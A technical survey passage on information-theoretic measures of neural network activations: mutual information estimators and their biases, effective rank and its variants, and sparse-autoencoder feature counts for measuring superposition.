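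Both groups also reduced the number of dimensions before estimating, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. Greenewald and colleagues projected onto the directions of highest variance (principal component analysis, or PCA). This is risky without noise, because PCA can discard any amount of information about a second variable, even all of it, as Butakov and colleagues proved. In the earlier example, PCA to one dimension keeps A, with its standard deviation of 10, and discards B, which held the answer to the yes/no question. Adding noise with standard deviation σ limits the loss, since a discarded direction with variance λ could then have carried at most ½ log₂(1 + λ/σ²) bits. For B this limit is 0.5 bits when σ is 1, but 3.3 bits when σ is 0.1, so in the second case the whole 1-bit answer could still be lost.

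The most useful change for interpretability is to replace the input with a discrete label Y, such as the language of the text:

I(T; Y) = h(T) − Σ p(y) h(T | Y = y)

Since MI with a label cannot exceed the label's entropy, the result is never infinite.

Estimating MI with a label still requires limited resolution. If the projection onto almost any direction identifies the prompt in exact arithmetic, it also identifies every label that the prompt determines, so the exact MI would equal the label's full entropy in nearly every direction. Practical estimates differ between directions because estimators treat the activations as samples from a smooth distribution, in which nearby points have similar probabilities of each label. An estimate of 0.5 bits is best read as the information available at the resolution that the estimator and the sample allow.

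### Soft quantisation of language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, brought the information plane to language models. Ordinary binning needs too much memory at that scale, so they used *soft quantisation*, which works as follows:

1. Rescale every activation to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Draw n random points on the unit sphere, to serve as bins.
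3. Compute the cosine between the activation and each point, divide by a temperature ε, and apply a softmax to get n probabilities.
4. Average these probabilities over all token positions and take the entropy of the average.
5. Divide by log n, so that the result lies between 0 and 1, and average over layers.

For example, with three points, cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, and a temperature of 0.25, the activation is 76% in the first bin, 23% in the second and 1% in the third. This soft assignment acts like noise because it is equivalent to choosing one bin at random with those probabilities. To get the MI with a label, the researchers repeat the entropy calculation for the activations with each label value and subtract the weighted average of the resulting entropies from the overall entropy.

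They could not use whole contexts as labels because most contexts occur only once. The simplest version used single tokens instead. *Complexity* is the MI between the activation and the current token, and *expressivity* is the MI between the activation and the next token. Other versions used sequences of up to four tokens.

In OLMo2 7B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. At about the time the model's loss levelled off, complexity began to fall slowly while expressivity held steady. This resembles the two phases from 2017. The 1-billion-parameter version went through the first phase but did not compress in the second. Across 47 models, the ratio of expressivity to complexity had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average benchmark scores, compared with −0.38 for complexity alone and 0.08 for expressivity alone. The scores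 correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with the MI between activations and a label for whether human raters had preferred or rejected a response.

These are correlations between finished models, so they do not show that compression improves performance. "Forgetting" also needs qualifying, because the injectivity results imply that the current token remains recoverable in principle. The falling MI means that activations for different tokens overlap more at this resolution. The labels do make the measure more informative than the one in 2017. A token does not determine the activation, because the rest of the context varies, so the estimate does not reduce to the entropy of the bins. But the reported values use whole activation vectors and average over layers, so they do not show which directions carry the information.

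### Binning and nearest neighbours

To compare directions or subspaces, a researcher needs an estimator that works on a particular set of coordinates. The simplest is *plug-in binning*. One counts how many of the N samples fall in each combination of bin b and label y, turns the counts into proportions p̂, and inserts them into the definition:

Î = Σ p̂(b, y) log₂ [ p̂(b, y) / (p̂(b) p̂(y)) ]

The mutual information estimate is usually too high, because chance differences between the classes look like dependence. When every bin is well filled, the excess is about (B − 1)(C − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for B bins, C classes and N samples. With 100 bins, two classes and 1,000 samples, this is 0.07 bits.

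The method fails in several dimensions. Ten dimensions with ten bins each make ten billion cells. If 10,000 activations are spread widely among them, nearly every one is alone in its cell, so the cell determines the label and the estimated MI with a balanced yes/no label is about 1 bit. The estimate would be about the same if the labels were random.

Nearest-neighbour methods adapt the cell size to the data. The *Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator* measures the distance rᵢ from each sample to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. If the neighbours are close, the density there must be high. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V_d rᵈ, where V_d is the volume of a ball with radius 1, so the density near sample i is roughly k/(N V_d rᵢᵈ). Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, which leads to

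ĥ = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + ln V_d + (d/N) Σ ln rᵢ

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers and corrects a bias for small ones. The result is in *nats*, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits.

We can check the estimator on the earlier example of the coin on the one-metre ruler. With 10,000 landing points and k = 1, the average of ln rᵢ should be about −10.48. The other terms are 9.21, 0.58 and 0.69, which add up to 10.48, so the estimate is 0, which matches the true entropy.

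The factor d in the last term is easy to leave out. Doubling the scale of a ten-dimensional activation should raise its entropy by 10 bits, 1 for each dimension, but without d the estimate would rise by only 1 bit. Neurons that often output exactly zero are a problem here too, because some of the distances are then zero.

For the MI between two continuous variables T and Y, one could estimate h(T), h(Y) and h(T, Y) separately, but their errors differ and do not cancel. The *KSG estimator* (named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger) reduces this problem by using the same distance for all three. For each sample, one finds the distance to its k-th neighbour in the joint space, taking the larger of the T-distance and the Y-distance. One then counts how many samples lie within that distance in T alone, nₜ, and in Y alone, n_y:

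Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₜ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

If the variables are closely related, samples that are close in T are also close in Y. The counts are then small and the estimate is high.

Ross (2014) adapted the idea to discrete labels. One finds the k-th nearest sample with the same label and counts how many samples of any label, m, are at least as close:

Î = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(N_y) + ψ(m)]

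Here N_y is the number of samples with that label. For a yes/no label with classes of equal size, if the classes form separate clusters, m equals k and the estimate is ψ(N) − ψ(N/2), or about 1 bit. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, m is about twice k and the estimate is near zero. This estimator is a sensible default for a single direction or a subspace of a few dimensions.

No refinement of these methods avoids the need for many more samples in higher dimensions. According to Greenewald and colleagues, the error of even the best possible estimator of unsmoothed entropy shrinks at a rate of about N^(−1/D) with N samples in D dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the error would therefore take about a thousand times as many samples, and no dataset would be large enough for a full residual stream.

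### Neural estimators and their ceiling

Neural estimators avoid estimating densities. They train a network, the *critic*, to give a score s(t, y) to each pair of values, high for real pairs and low for pairs matched at random. *MINE* uses the inequality

I(T; Y) ≥ E_real[s(t, y)] − ln E_random[exp s(t, y)]

where E is an average over pairs of the given kind. A critic that gives every pair the same score yields a bound of zero. The bound becomes exact when the score is the logarithm of how much more likely the pair is to occur together than by chance. In practice the second term depends heavily on a few pairs with very high scores, so estimates vary widely from run to run. They can also exceed the true MI, because the researcher has only a sample from which to calculate the averages.

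*InfoNCE* is steadier. It takes a batch of K real pairs and tests how well the critic can match each tᵢ to its own partner yᵢ among all K candidates:

I(T; Y) ≥ ln K + average of ln [ exp s(tᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp s(tᵢ, yⱼ) ]

The fraction cannot exceed 1, so the bound cannot exceed ln K nats. With a batch of 128, the highest possible estimate is 7 bits, however large the true MI is.

McAllester and Stratos proved that a similar ceiling applies far more generally. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound much above log N from N samples, according to the summary by Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. They give an example in which X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is the number of the interval X falls into, out of n equal intervals. The MI is log₂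 n bits, but fewer than n samples cannot cover all the intervals. From 10,000 samples one can establish about 13 bits, whereas 100 bits would take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ samples. The ceiling rules out measuring the full information about a long text, which can easily run to hundreds of bits, but it hardly matters for a label with eight values, which has at most 3 bits.

Assumptions can raise the ceiling. If T and Y are jointly Gaussian, their MI depends only on their canonical correlations ρᵢ, the correlations between the best-matched pairs of directions in the two spaces:

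I(T; Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

Under the Gaussian formula, a single correlation of 0.9 gives 1.2 bits of mutual information (MI). The formula takes little compute and is accurate for Gaussian data, but it can overestimate or underestimate MI for other data. High MI is hard to measure even for Gaussian data, because near ρ = 1 a tiny error in the correlation changes the result a lot.

Recent tests also include two newer families of estimators. *f-DIME* trains a critic but uses it to estimate the ratio of densities directly, which avoids MINE's unstable second term. *MINDE* uses diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. It gradually adds noise to the data and trains networks to estimate the direction in which the density rises most steeply, with and without knowledge of the other variable. It then adds up the squared difference between the two estimates over all noise levels.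 *InfoBridge* (Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) notes that MINDE has a bias that disappears only if the noising process runs forever, and proposes a related estimator without it.

### Which estimator to trust

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) compared estimators on a problem roughly like estimating MI from activations. They generated ten pairs of correlated numbers with a total MI of 4 bits, then passed the numbers on each side of the pairs through a fixed random network to produce two 500-dimensional vectors. Their method combines a critic such as InfoNCE's with a rule for when to stop training and a correction for sample size.

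| Estimator | Estimate from 256 samples | Estimate from 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Abdelaleem and colleagues' method | 4.1 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Best f-DIME variant | 1.14 bits | 3.51 bits |
| MINDE, conditional variant | failed | 131 bits |
| MINDE, joint variant | failed | 412 bits |

KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits and did not approach 4 bits as the sample grew. The two MINDE results are obviously wrong, but the f-DIME estimate of 1.14 bits is more likely to mislead a researcher because it looks plausible.

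The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' method, which works best when a few hidden variables account for the dependence, as they did here. With 100 hidden variables instead of ten, InfoNCE recovered only part of the 4 bits even from around 100,000 samples. The reported uncertainty also does not cover every error. The estimate from the larger sample was 0.3 bits too low, but its reported uncertainty was ±0.1 bits.

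Foresti and colleagues tested a wider range of problems and found that no estimator was best on all of them. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least compute. Diffusion-based estimators did best when both the dimension and the MI were high. On one 64-dimensional Gaussian problem, the conditional variant of MINDE recovered about 100 of 128 nats, far more than critic-based methods can. But it needed the most data and tended to overestimate when data was short, which fits its result in the 4-bit test. It was also sensitive to the shape of each variable's distribution. When the researchers transformed the same Gaussian variables into uniform ones, which leaves the MI unchanged, it recovered only about 50 nats.

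The test most relevant to interpretability used activations from an image classifier. It paired images of the same class, so each pair shared only its class, which carries up to 2.3 nats of information. On 16-dimensional activations, KSG was off by at most 0.01 nats. On 512-dimensional activations, KSG did not finish within the time limit and MINDE was numerically unstable, but MINE and InfoNCE were within 0.05 nats of the true value. On the raw pixels of the same images, the critic-based methods failed completely.

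Foresti and colleagues conclude that it is worth compressing data before estimating MI, even with neural estimators. The warning about PCA still applies, because PCA keeps whatever varies most, whereas the classifier had learned to keep the class information. For language models, this implies that an estimate on a few well-chosen directions is more reliable than one on the whole activation, provided those directions retain the property of interest. If the researcher used labels to choose the directions, the estimate should come from fresh data, because directions that separate the classes by chance in the original sample will look informative there.

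### Checks on an estimate

Some errors are visible without extra computation. The estimated MI with a label should not exceed the label's entropy, and the estimate for a subspace should not exceed the estimate for the full activation. When estimating MI with the input instead of a label, a value close to log₂ N usually means that the estimator distinguishes every sample and has reached its maximum value.

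A stronger test is to shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again. Shuffling destroys any real relationship between activations and labels, so the estimate should fall to about zero. In the example with ten billion cells, it would stay at 1 bit, which would reveal the problem. Repeating the shuffle about a hundred times shows how large an estimate can arise by chance. If several token positions come from one text and share its label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole texts. Positions in the same text resemble one another, so shuffling their labels individually would make the chance level look too low.

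Shuffling does not detect estimates that are too low, since an estimator that always returned zero would pass. Subsampling can help. Abdelaleem and colleagues estimate the MI on the full dataset, on two halves, on three thirds, and so on up to ten tenths. If the average estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extend the line to estimate the MI for unlimited data. If the averages curve strongly, they report the estimate as unreliable. The f-DIME estimate of 1.14 bits passed their numerical test for curvature, although the line ran visibly above the points for the smallest subsets, so looking at the plot is important too.

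Even a perfectly stable estimate can be wrong, as f-DIME's 3.51 bits was, so a researcher can also test the estimator on synthetic data with a known MI and the same number of samples and dimensions as the real data. One way to build this data is to toss a fair coin for each real activation and shift the activation a long way along a fixed direction for heads, or equally far the opposite way for tails. The label is the result of the toss, recorded wrongly one time in ten. One can recover the toss from the shifted activation almost perfectly, so the true MI with the label is very close to 0.53 bits, as with the unreliable friend's report. A smaller shift would make the test harder, and one can calculate the new MI by numerical integration if the added signal is in an extra coordinate with known noise. An estimator that is far off on this test will probably not do better on a property whose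 MI is unknown.

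## Counting how many directions or features are in use

Estimating entropy or mutual information (MI) in hundreds of dimensions usually takes more data than is available. Some measures need less data because they depend only on how evenly a total splits into parts. The total can be the variance of an activation, split among directions, or the activity of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), split among its features. The shares sum to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy in bits. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective number of parts.

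A fair six-sided die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and 2^2.58 is about 6, the number of faces. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so it has 2^0.47, or about 1.4, effective outcomes.

### Effective rank and its relatives

For variance, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Record the activation at many positions and subtract the mean activation.
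2. Compute the covariance matrix, whose entries show how each pair of dimensions varies together.
3. Find its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These are the variances along the directions that PCA finds.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all to get its share, pᵢ.
5. Take the entropy of the shares and exponentiate it:

effective rank = 2^H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so the *effective rank* is 2^1.75, or about 3.36, compared with 4 for four equal shares.

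Janik and Witaszczyk (2020) proposed this number under the name "effective dimension" in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*. They objected to the usual alternative, counting how many directions hold some fraction of the variance, such as 95%, because the fraction is arbitrary. The effective rank also avoids the problem of rotated axes, because rotating the activation space doesn't change the eigenvalues.

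Shannon entropy is one member of a family, the *Rényi entropies*, which have an adjustable order α:

S_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, S_α becomes the ordinary entropy. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) calls S_α *matrix-based entropy* and computes it from the matrix of dot products between all pairs of activations. For mean-centred activations, this matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant factor that cancels when the eigenvalues are converted to shares.

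Each order gives its own effective number, 2^S_α. Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues, which is the ordinary rank. Order 2 gives the *participation ratio*:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

In the example, the participation ratio is 1 / 0.34375, or 2.91. One can compute it without finding the eigenvalues, because the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix.

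The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows, and the two agree when all the non-zero shares are equal. They can differ greatly when many directions each have a little variance, because the participation ratio mostly reflects the few largest shares. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the effective rank is more sensitive to this tail of small shares. For example, if one direction has half the variance and 999 others split the rest equally, the effective rank is 63 but the participation ratio is 4.0.

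The name "effective rank" is no guide to which of these numbers a paper reports. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), *Differential Functionalism* (2026), *DOTResize* (2025) and Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, all use it for something other than the quantity above:

| What "effective rank" means | Source | Value for shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
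| Exponential of the entropy of singular-value shares | *Latent Thinking Optimization* | 3.83 |
| Participation ratio | *Differential Functionalism* | 2.91 |
| Number of directions needed to exceed 99% of the variance | *DOTResize* | 4 |
| Sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest | Peleg and colleagues | 2 |

### Choices that change the count

Singular values are the most common source of confusion. If each activation vector is a row of a matrix, the matrix's singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues above. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the count computed from singular values is never lower than the count computed from eigenvalues. Skean and colleagues state a theorem that effective rank, which their proof computes from singular values, cannot exceed the exponential of matrix-based entropy, which uses eigenvalues. The example above is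 a counterexample, because the singular values give 3.83 and the eigenvalues give 3.36. Their measurements do not depend on the theorem.

The two versions can differ by a factor of more than 100 on real activations. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured both at the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 dimensions. Massive activations put 99.5% of the variance in one direction. The eigenvalue version was 1.06, and the singular-value version was 121. After Wang rescaled every activation to the same length, the eigenvalue version rose to 309.

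Centring also affects the count. Suppose the four-direction example has a total variance of 1, and the mean activation has length 3 and is at right angles to all four directions. Without centring (step 1), the mean counts as a fifth direction with 90% of the total, and the effective rank drops from 3.36 to 1.56. Centring can also reverse a trend. When Wang trained the model with too high a learning rate, the centred singular-value count fell in all three runs, while the uncentred count rose in two of them.

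The number of samples also limits the count. *BenchScope* (2026) points out that a matrix has no more non-zero singular values than its smaller side, so the activations from a 30-token prompt cannot have an effective rank above 30, however large the model. The count can be too low even with thousands of samples. If activations spread equally across all 4,096 dimensions of a residual stream, the true participation ratio is 4,096, but the estimate from N samples of Gaussian data is about 4,096 / (1 + 4,096/N), which is 804 for 1,000 samples and 2,906 for 10,000. Two layers are therefore comparable only at the same sample size, and even then the bias is larger for the layer that uses more directions.

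Some papers divide the effective rank by the number of dimensions. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that this fraction was lower in the MLP activations of larger models. Larger models have more dimensions, so a lower fraction does not mean they use fewer directions. The neuron counts described earlier had the same pattern, with a smaller share but a larger number in larger models.

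### Why a high count need not mean more information

Matrix-based entropy is computed from shares of variance, which take the place of probabilities in the formula but don't describe anything random. It is therefore different from the entropy of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 adds 3.3 bits of differential entropy per dimension but doesn't change the variance shares, so the effective rank stays the same.

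Matrix-based entropy does not limit how much information the activations carry. Skean and colleagues relate it to a bound on the MI between the input and the representation, but only by analogy, and the analogy fails in simple cases. For example, if 1,000 equally likely inputs produce activations at 1,000 different points along one line, each activation identifies its input, so the MI is about 10 bits. But the matrix-based entropy of the centred activations is zero, because all the variance lies in one direction.

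The count also does not show what the directions represent. In the earlier example, where one dimension held noise and the other held the answer to a yes/no question, the effective rank is 1.06 because the noise has 99% of the variance. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation would raise it to 2. The calculation uses only variances and covariances, so it cannot distinguish a direction with two sharp clusters from a Gaussian one with the same variance.

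Janik and Witaszczyk trained an image classifier on several datasets, including one whose labels they had replaced with random ones, so that the network could succeed only by memorising the images. Three of the five training runs on that dataset succeeded, and those three networks had a higher effective dimension in their last block of layers than networks trained on any of the real tasks in the comparison. Effective dimension therefore reflected how hard the task was rather than whether there was anything general to learn.

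### The middle layers of language models

People who use a language model to turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search or clustering usually take the vectors from its last layer. Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 such tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. Some middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task, and the average gain ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model. The result held for transformers and for Mamba, which has a different architecture.

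Skean and colleagues measured *prompt entropy*, the matrix-based entropy of the token activations within a single prompt, on text from Wikipedia. In Pythia-410M, a model that predicts the next token, prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. In BERT, which reads the whole text at once, it stayed high throughout. An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture had the same dip, but four other image models did not. They concluded that next-token training causes the model to compress its input in the middle layers, discarding noise and keeping useful features.

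The better performance of middle layers was measured directly, but this explanation for it is less certain. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the dip in entropy to the massive activation at the first token. When they removed the MLP output that creates this activation in Llama 3 8B, normalised entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

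One token can dominate prompt entropy because the measure does not subtract the mean and weights each token by its squared length. In a prompt of 100 tokens, if the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for at least 99.99% of the total squared length. The entropy is then close to zero no matter how the other 99 activations are arranged, so a low value is not evidence that the model has compressed the text. Leaving out the first token, or rescaling all activations to the same length, would test for compression more directly.

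Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, found that choosing layers with high entropy worked well for speculative decoding, which is evidence against the idea that low entropy marks the most useful layers. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The draft model receives activations from a few of the large model's layers, which engineers usually choose by position. Goel and colleagues instead searched for the set of layers whose joined activations had the highest matrix-based entropy. On Qwen3-4B, their three layers increased the number of accepted tokens per step by 1.6–2.2% over the usual three. A single layer chosen for high entropy did about as well as the usual three, and the set with the lowest entropy did worst.

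The gains are small, and entropy was not the only criterion. In Llama-3.1-8B the first layer also had high entropy, so Goel and colleagues added a rule that when only one layer is chosen, it must come from the second half of the network. The last layer of Qwen3-4B had very low entropy by itself, yet it was in both the best and the worst sets of layers. It probably helped in the best set because it added directions that the other two layers lacked. A draft model needs layers that predict the next tokens well, and entropy does not measure this.

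### Effective rank during training

The loss of a language model falls fairly steadily during training, but the effective rank does not. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed it through the saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. They ran each checkpoint on about 10,000 passages of web text, took the last layer's activation at the final token of each, and computed the eigenvalue version with centring. (They call it RankMe, a name that Wang reserves for the singular-value version.)

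The effective rank changed in three phases during training. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew by a factor of two to three, and finally shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. OLMo-2 7B went through a further expansion and contraction late in training. The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers.

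The second and third phases coincided with different kinds of learning. Li and colleagues compared each Pythia model's predictions with those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest matching phrase in the training data and predicts whatever usually followed it. Agreement between the two peaked near the end of the expansion. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose through both phases.

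Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a tiny linear model, which makes a general cause plausible. The model had fewer dimensions than output classes, and some classes were more common than others. Common classes separated first, and the representation expanded. Rare classes separated later and had to reuse existing directions, so variance concentrated in those directions. The contraction disappeared when the classes were equally common or the model had enough dimensions for all of them. The researchers note that in full-size models, the link between the phases and particular abilities is only a correlation.

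Later training also changed the effective rank. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the effective rank rose during training on example responses and on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. A narrower range of solutions would explain both results, although they come from one model and one test.

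A high effective rank does not guarantee that a model is healthy, though some researchers use a falling rank as a warning sign. Wang trained one copy of Qwen3-0.6B on just eight repeated examples and another copy normally. The first copy's loss on held-out text was 75% higher, yet its effective rank was 329, against 175 for the normally trained copy. Its variance had moved out of the leading direction into many minor ones. A monitor that checked only for falling rank would have rated the damaged model as the healthier of the two. *Latent Thinking Optimization* treats a high effective rank as a sign of noisy features.

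Wang then built a monitor for changes in either direction. It detected all three kinds of damage in the test, but it was earlier than the loss on held-out text in only one of nine cases. Since that loss takes little compute to measure, the spectrum was more useful for identifying the kind of damage than for detecting it early.

Li and colleagues tested whether the high-variance directions are the ones a model relies on. Removing the ten directions with the most variance barely changed accuracy on SciQ, which went from 83.8% to 84.9% in Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 96.6% in OLMo-2-7B. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 22.5% and 15.5%, no better than guessing among four options. This agrees with Salfati's results for GPT-2. An effective rank of ten would therefore not mean that ten directions are enough for the model to work.

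### Effective features in a sparse autoencoder

No method based on the covariance matrix can detect superposition. In N dimensions, the matrix has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, so the effective rank can't exceed N, even if the network represents many more features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to the features of an SAE instead, since an SAE can have far more features than the layer has dimensions.

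Let zᵢ(s) be the activation of feature i on sample s. The share of each feature is its total activation divided by the total for all features:

pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢ(s)| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼ(s)|

The number of *effective features* is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and the *superposition ratio* divides it by the number of neurons:

F = 2^H(p) and ψ = F / N

If a layer of two neurons has four features with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, then F is 3.36 and ψ is 3.36/2 = 1.68. A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean superposition.

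To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, each of which had to compress 20 features into five neurons. They varied how rare the features were, which changes how many a network stores. For each network, they computed a reference value directly from its weights, then trained an SAE on its activations and calculated ψ from the SAE alone. The two values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure ranks networks correctly when the features are directions and the SAE suits the problem. It does not show that the counts are right, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged.

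### What the source coding theorem supports

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, and they base this on Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem gives the length of the shortest lossless code, which is about H(p) bits per symbol on average when symbols occur independently with probabilities p. The exponential 2^H(p) is the effective size of the alphabet, not a number of neurons.

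If 1,000 features are equally common and exactly one is active at a time, F is 1,000. Ten neurons that are each either on or off can still record which feature is active without loss, because they have 1,024 possible patterns.

One could instead require every feature's direction to be at right angles to all the others, so that reading one feature never picks up another. This is closer to the usual meaning of interference in this field. The features then need as many neurons as there are features, however rarely some of them fire. If one feature has half the total activation and 999 others split the rest equally, F is 63, but the features need 1,000 neurons.

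The claim is partly right, because F cannot exceed the number of features that the SAE uses. If F is greater than N, there are more features than neurons, and some of their directions must overlap. But a ratio F/N below 1 is not evidence that superposition is absent. In a layer of 500 neurons, the 1,000 unequal features above would have a ratio of only 0.13, although their directions could not all be at right angles.

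F also doesn't measure which features are active together. Two features that always fire together and with the same strength count as two, although one direction could represent both. Two layers can also have the same F even if one activates its features one at a time and the other activates them all at once. This difference matters for superposition because features interfere only when they are active together.

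### Results with effective features

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to study several kinds of network, and they describe these findings as exploratory.

Dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, reduced F by up to half. Dropout encourages a network to store each feature in several neurons, so it might have been expected to increase superposition instead. The researchers suggest that the redundant copies use up capacity, leaving room for fewer features. Consistent with this explanation, wide networks were less affected than narrow ones.

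Some small networks first memorise their training examples and much later suddenly begin to solve new ones, which is called grokking. In a network learning to add numbers modulo 53, F dropped sharply at that point. During training, its correlation with the local learning coefficient, a separate estimate of a model's complexity, was 0.91. The result comes from a single training run.

On two algorithmic tasks, transformers that reverse a short sequence had 12 effective features, and transformers that sort one had 10. When Bereska and colleagues gave the networks fewer dimensions than that, the number of effective features (F) fell along with the number of dimensions, and performance collapsed. The networks did not use superposition, probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input.

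In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered before the end. It peaked at the 512-dimensional output of an early MLP. The paper gives two figures for this peak, 5,600 and 10,000, or about 11 and 20 features per dimension. Both are well below the 21,000 SAE features that were active at least once, because rare and weak features add little to F.

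Small, deliberate changes to an image can cause a classifier to mislabel it. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on such images, makes it more robust. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition causes the vulnerability, in which case adversarial training should reduce superposition. It did so for difficult tasks and narrow networks, with F falling by up to 60% when there were ten classes. But with only two classes, F rose to as much as double, and in a large image network it fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. If the measure is sound, a network can become more robust without a reduction in superposition.

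The uncertainty about the SAEs affects all these comparisons. The researchers trained a separate SAE for almost every network, usually with the same weight on the penalty for feature activations. The effect of that weight depends on the scale of the network's activations, because reconstruction error grows with the square of the scale, while the penalty grows only in proportion to it. Halving all the activations would double the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Dropout and adversarial training could both change the scale, so some of the change in F may come from the SAE rather than the network's features.

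### How the count depends on the dictionary

An SAE with a larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, which raises F even though the network is the same. Bereska and colleagues checked this on a network with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. As the dictionary grew, F levelled off with a penalty of 0.1 or more but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed nearly everything.

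The plateau is reassuring, but it does not establish a true count, because the number changes with the penalty. The paper recommends comparing F only between networks analysed with identical settings.

Some representations have no natural number of features. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a position on a circle in a plane. An SAE could cover the circle with 24 directions, one for each hour, or with 1,440, one for each minute. F would be roughly 24 or 1,440, and the superposition ratio roughly 12 or 720, even though the network represents a single variable that needs only two dimensions.

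*Description length* is one way to choose between dictionaries. This method treats the SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each activation, the sender must state which features are active, how strongly, and what error remains. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey used this method in 2024. As Bereska and colleagues summarise it, the best SAE balances accurate reconstruction against the complexity of the description.

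Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, 50 of which are active on each token, and the sender uses 8 bits for the strength of each active feature. There are about 2⁴⁸⁶ ways to choose 50 features out of 16,384, so naming the active ones takes 486 bits. Their strengths take 400, for a total of 886 bits per token. With a dictionary twice as large, naming each active feature takes more bits. At the same error, the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it needs 47 or fewer active features per token. If it splits old features into narrower ones without reducing how many are active, the description gets longer.

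This penalises needless splitting, which F rewards. In the circle example, the 1,440 narrow directions would be worth using only if they reduced the error enough to compensate. The answer still depends on how precisely the sender must reproduce the activation, much as binned entropy depends on bin width. The measure also treats all errors of the same size alike, although the network may be far more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others.

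## Finding directions whose values are far from Gaussian

PCA and the effective rank ignore the shape of a distribution, but *projection pursuit* uses it to search for interesting directions, usually those along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. Like PCA, it needs no labels, but it can also find a signal whose variance is no larger than that of the surrounding noise. *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (2023) points out that this case is difficult for PCA.

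### Why most directions look Gaussian

Suppose an activation is the sum of several hundred independent features, each with its own direction. Projecting it onto a random direction mixes the features, and usually none dominates. By the central limit theorem, the projected values are then close to Gaussian, even if the individual features are not. A direction that picks out one feature avoids this mixing. If that feature is selective (absent from most inputs and strong on a few), most values along the direction cluster together and the rest form a long tail.

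Diaconis and Freedman proved a similar result without assuming independent features. Meckes (2008) explains in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* that, by their theorem, most projections of a large set of high-dimensional vectors are close to Gaussian if the vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another. Meckes also showed that the expected number of random tries needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian direction grows exponentially with the dimension. A researcher therefore needs an algorithm that improves a direction step by step.

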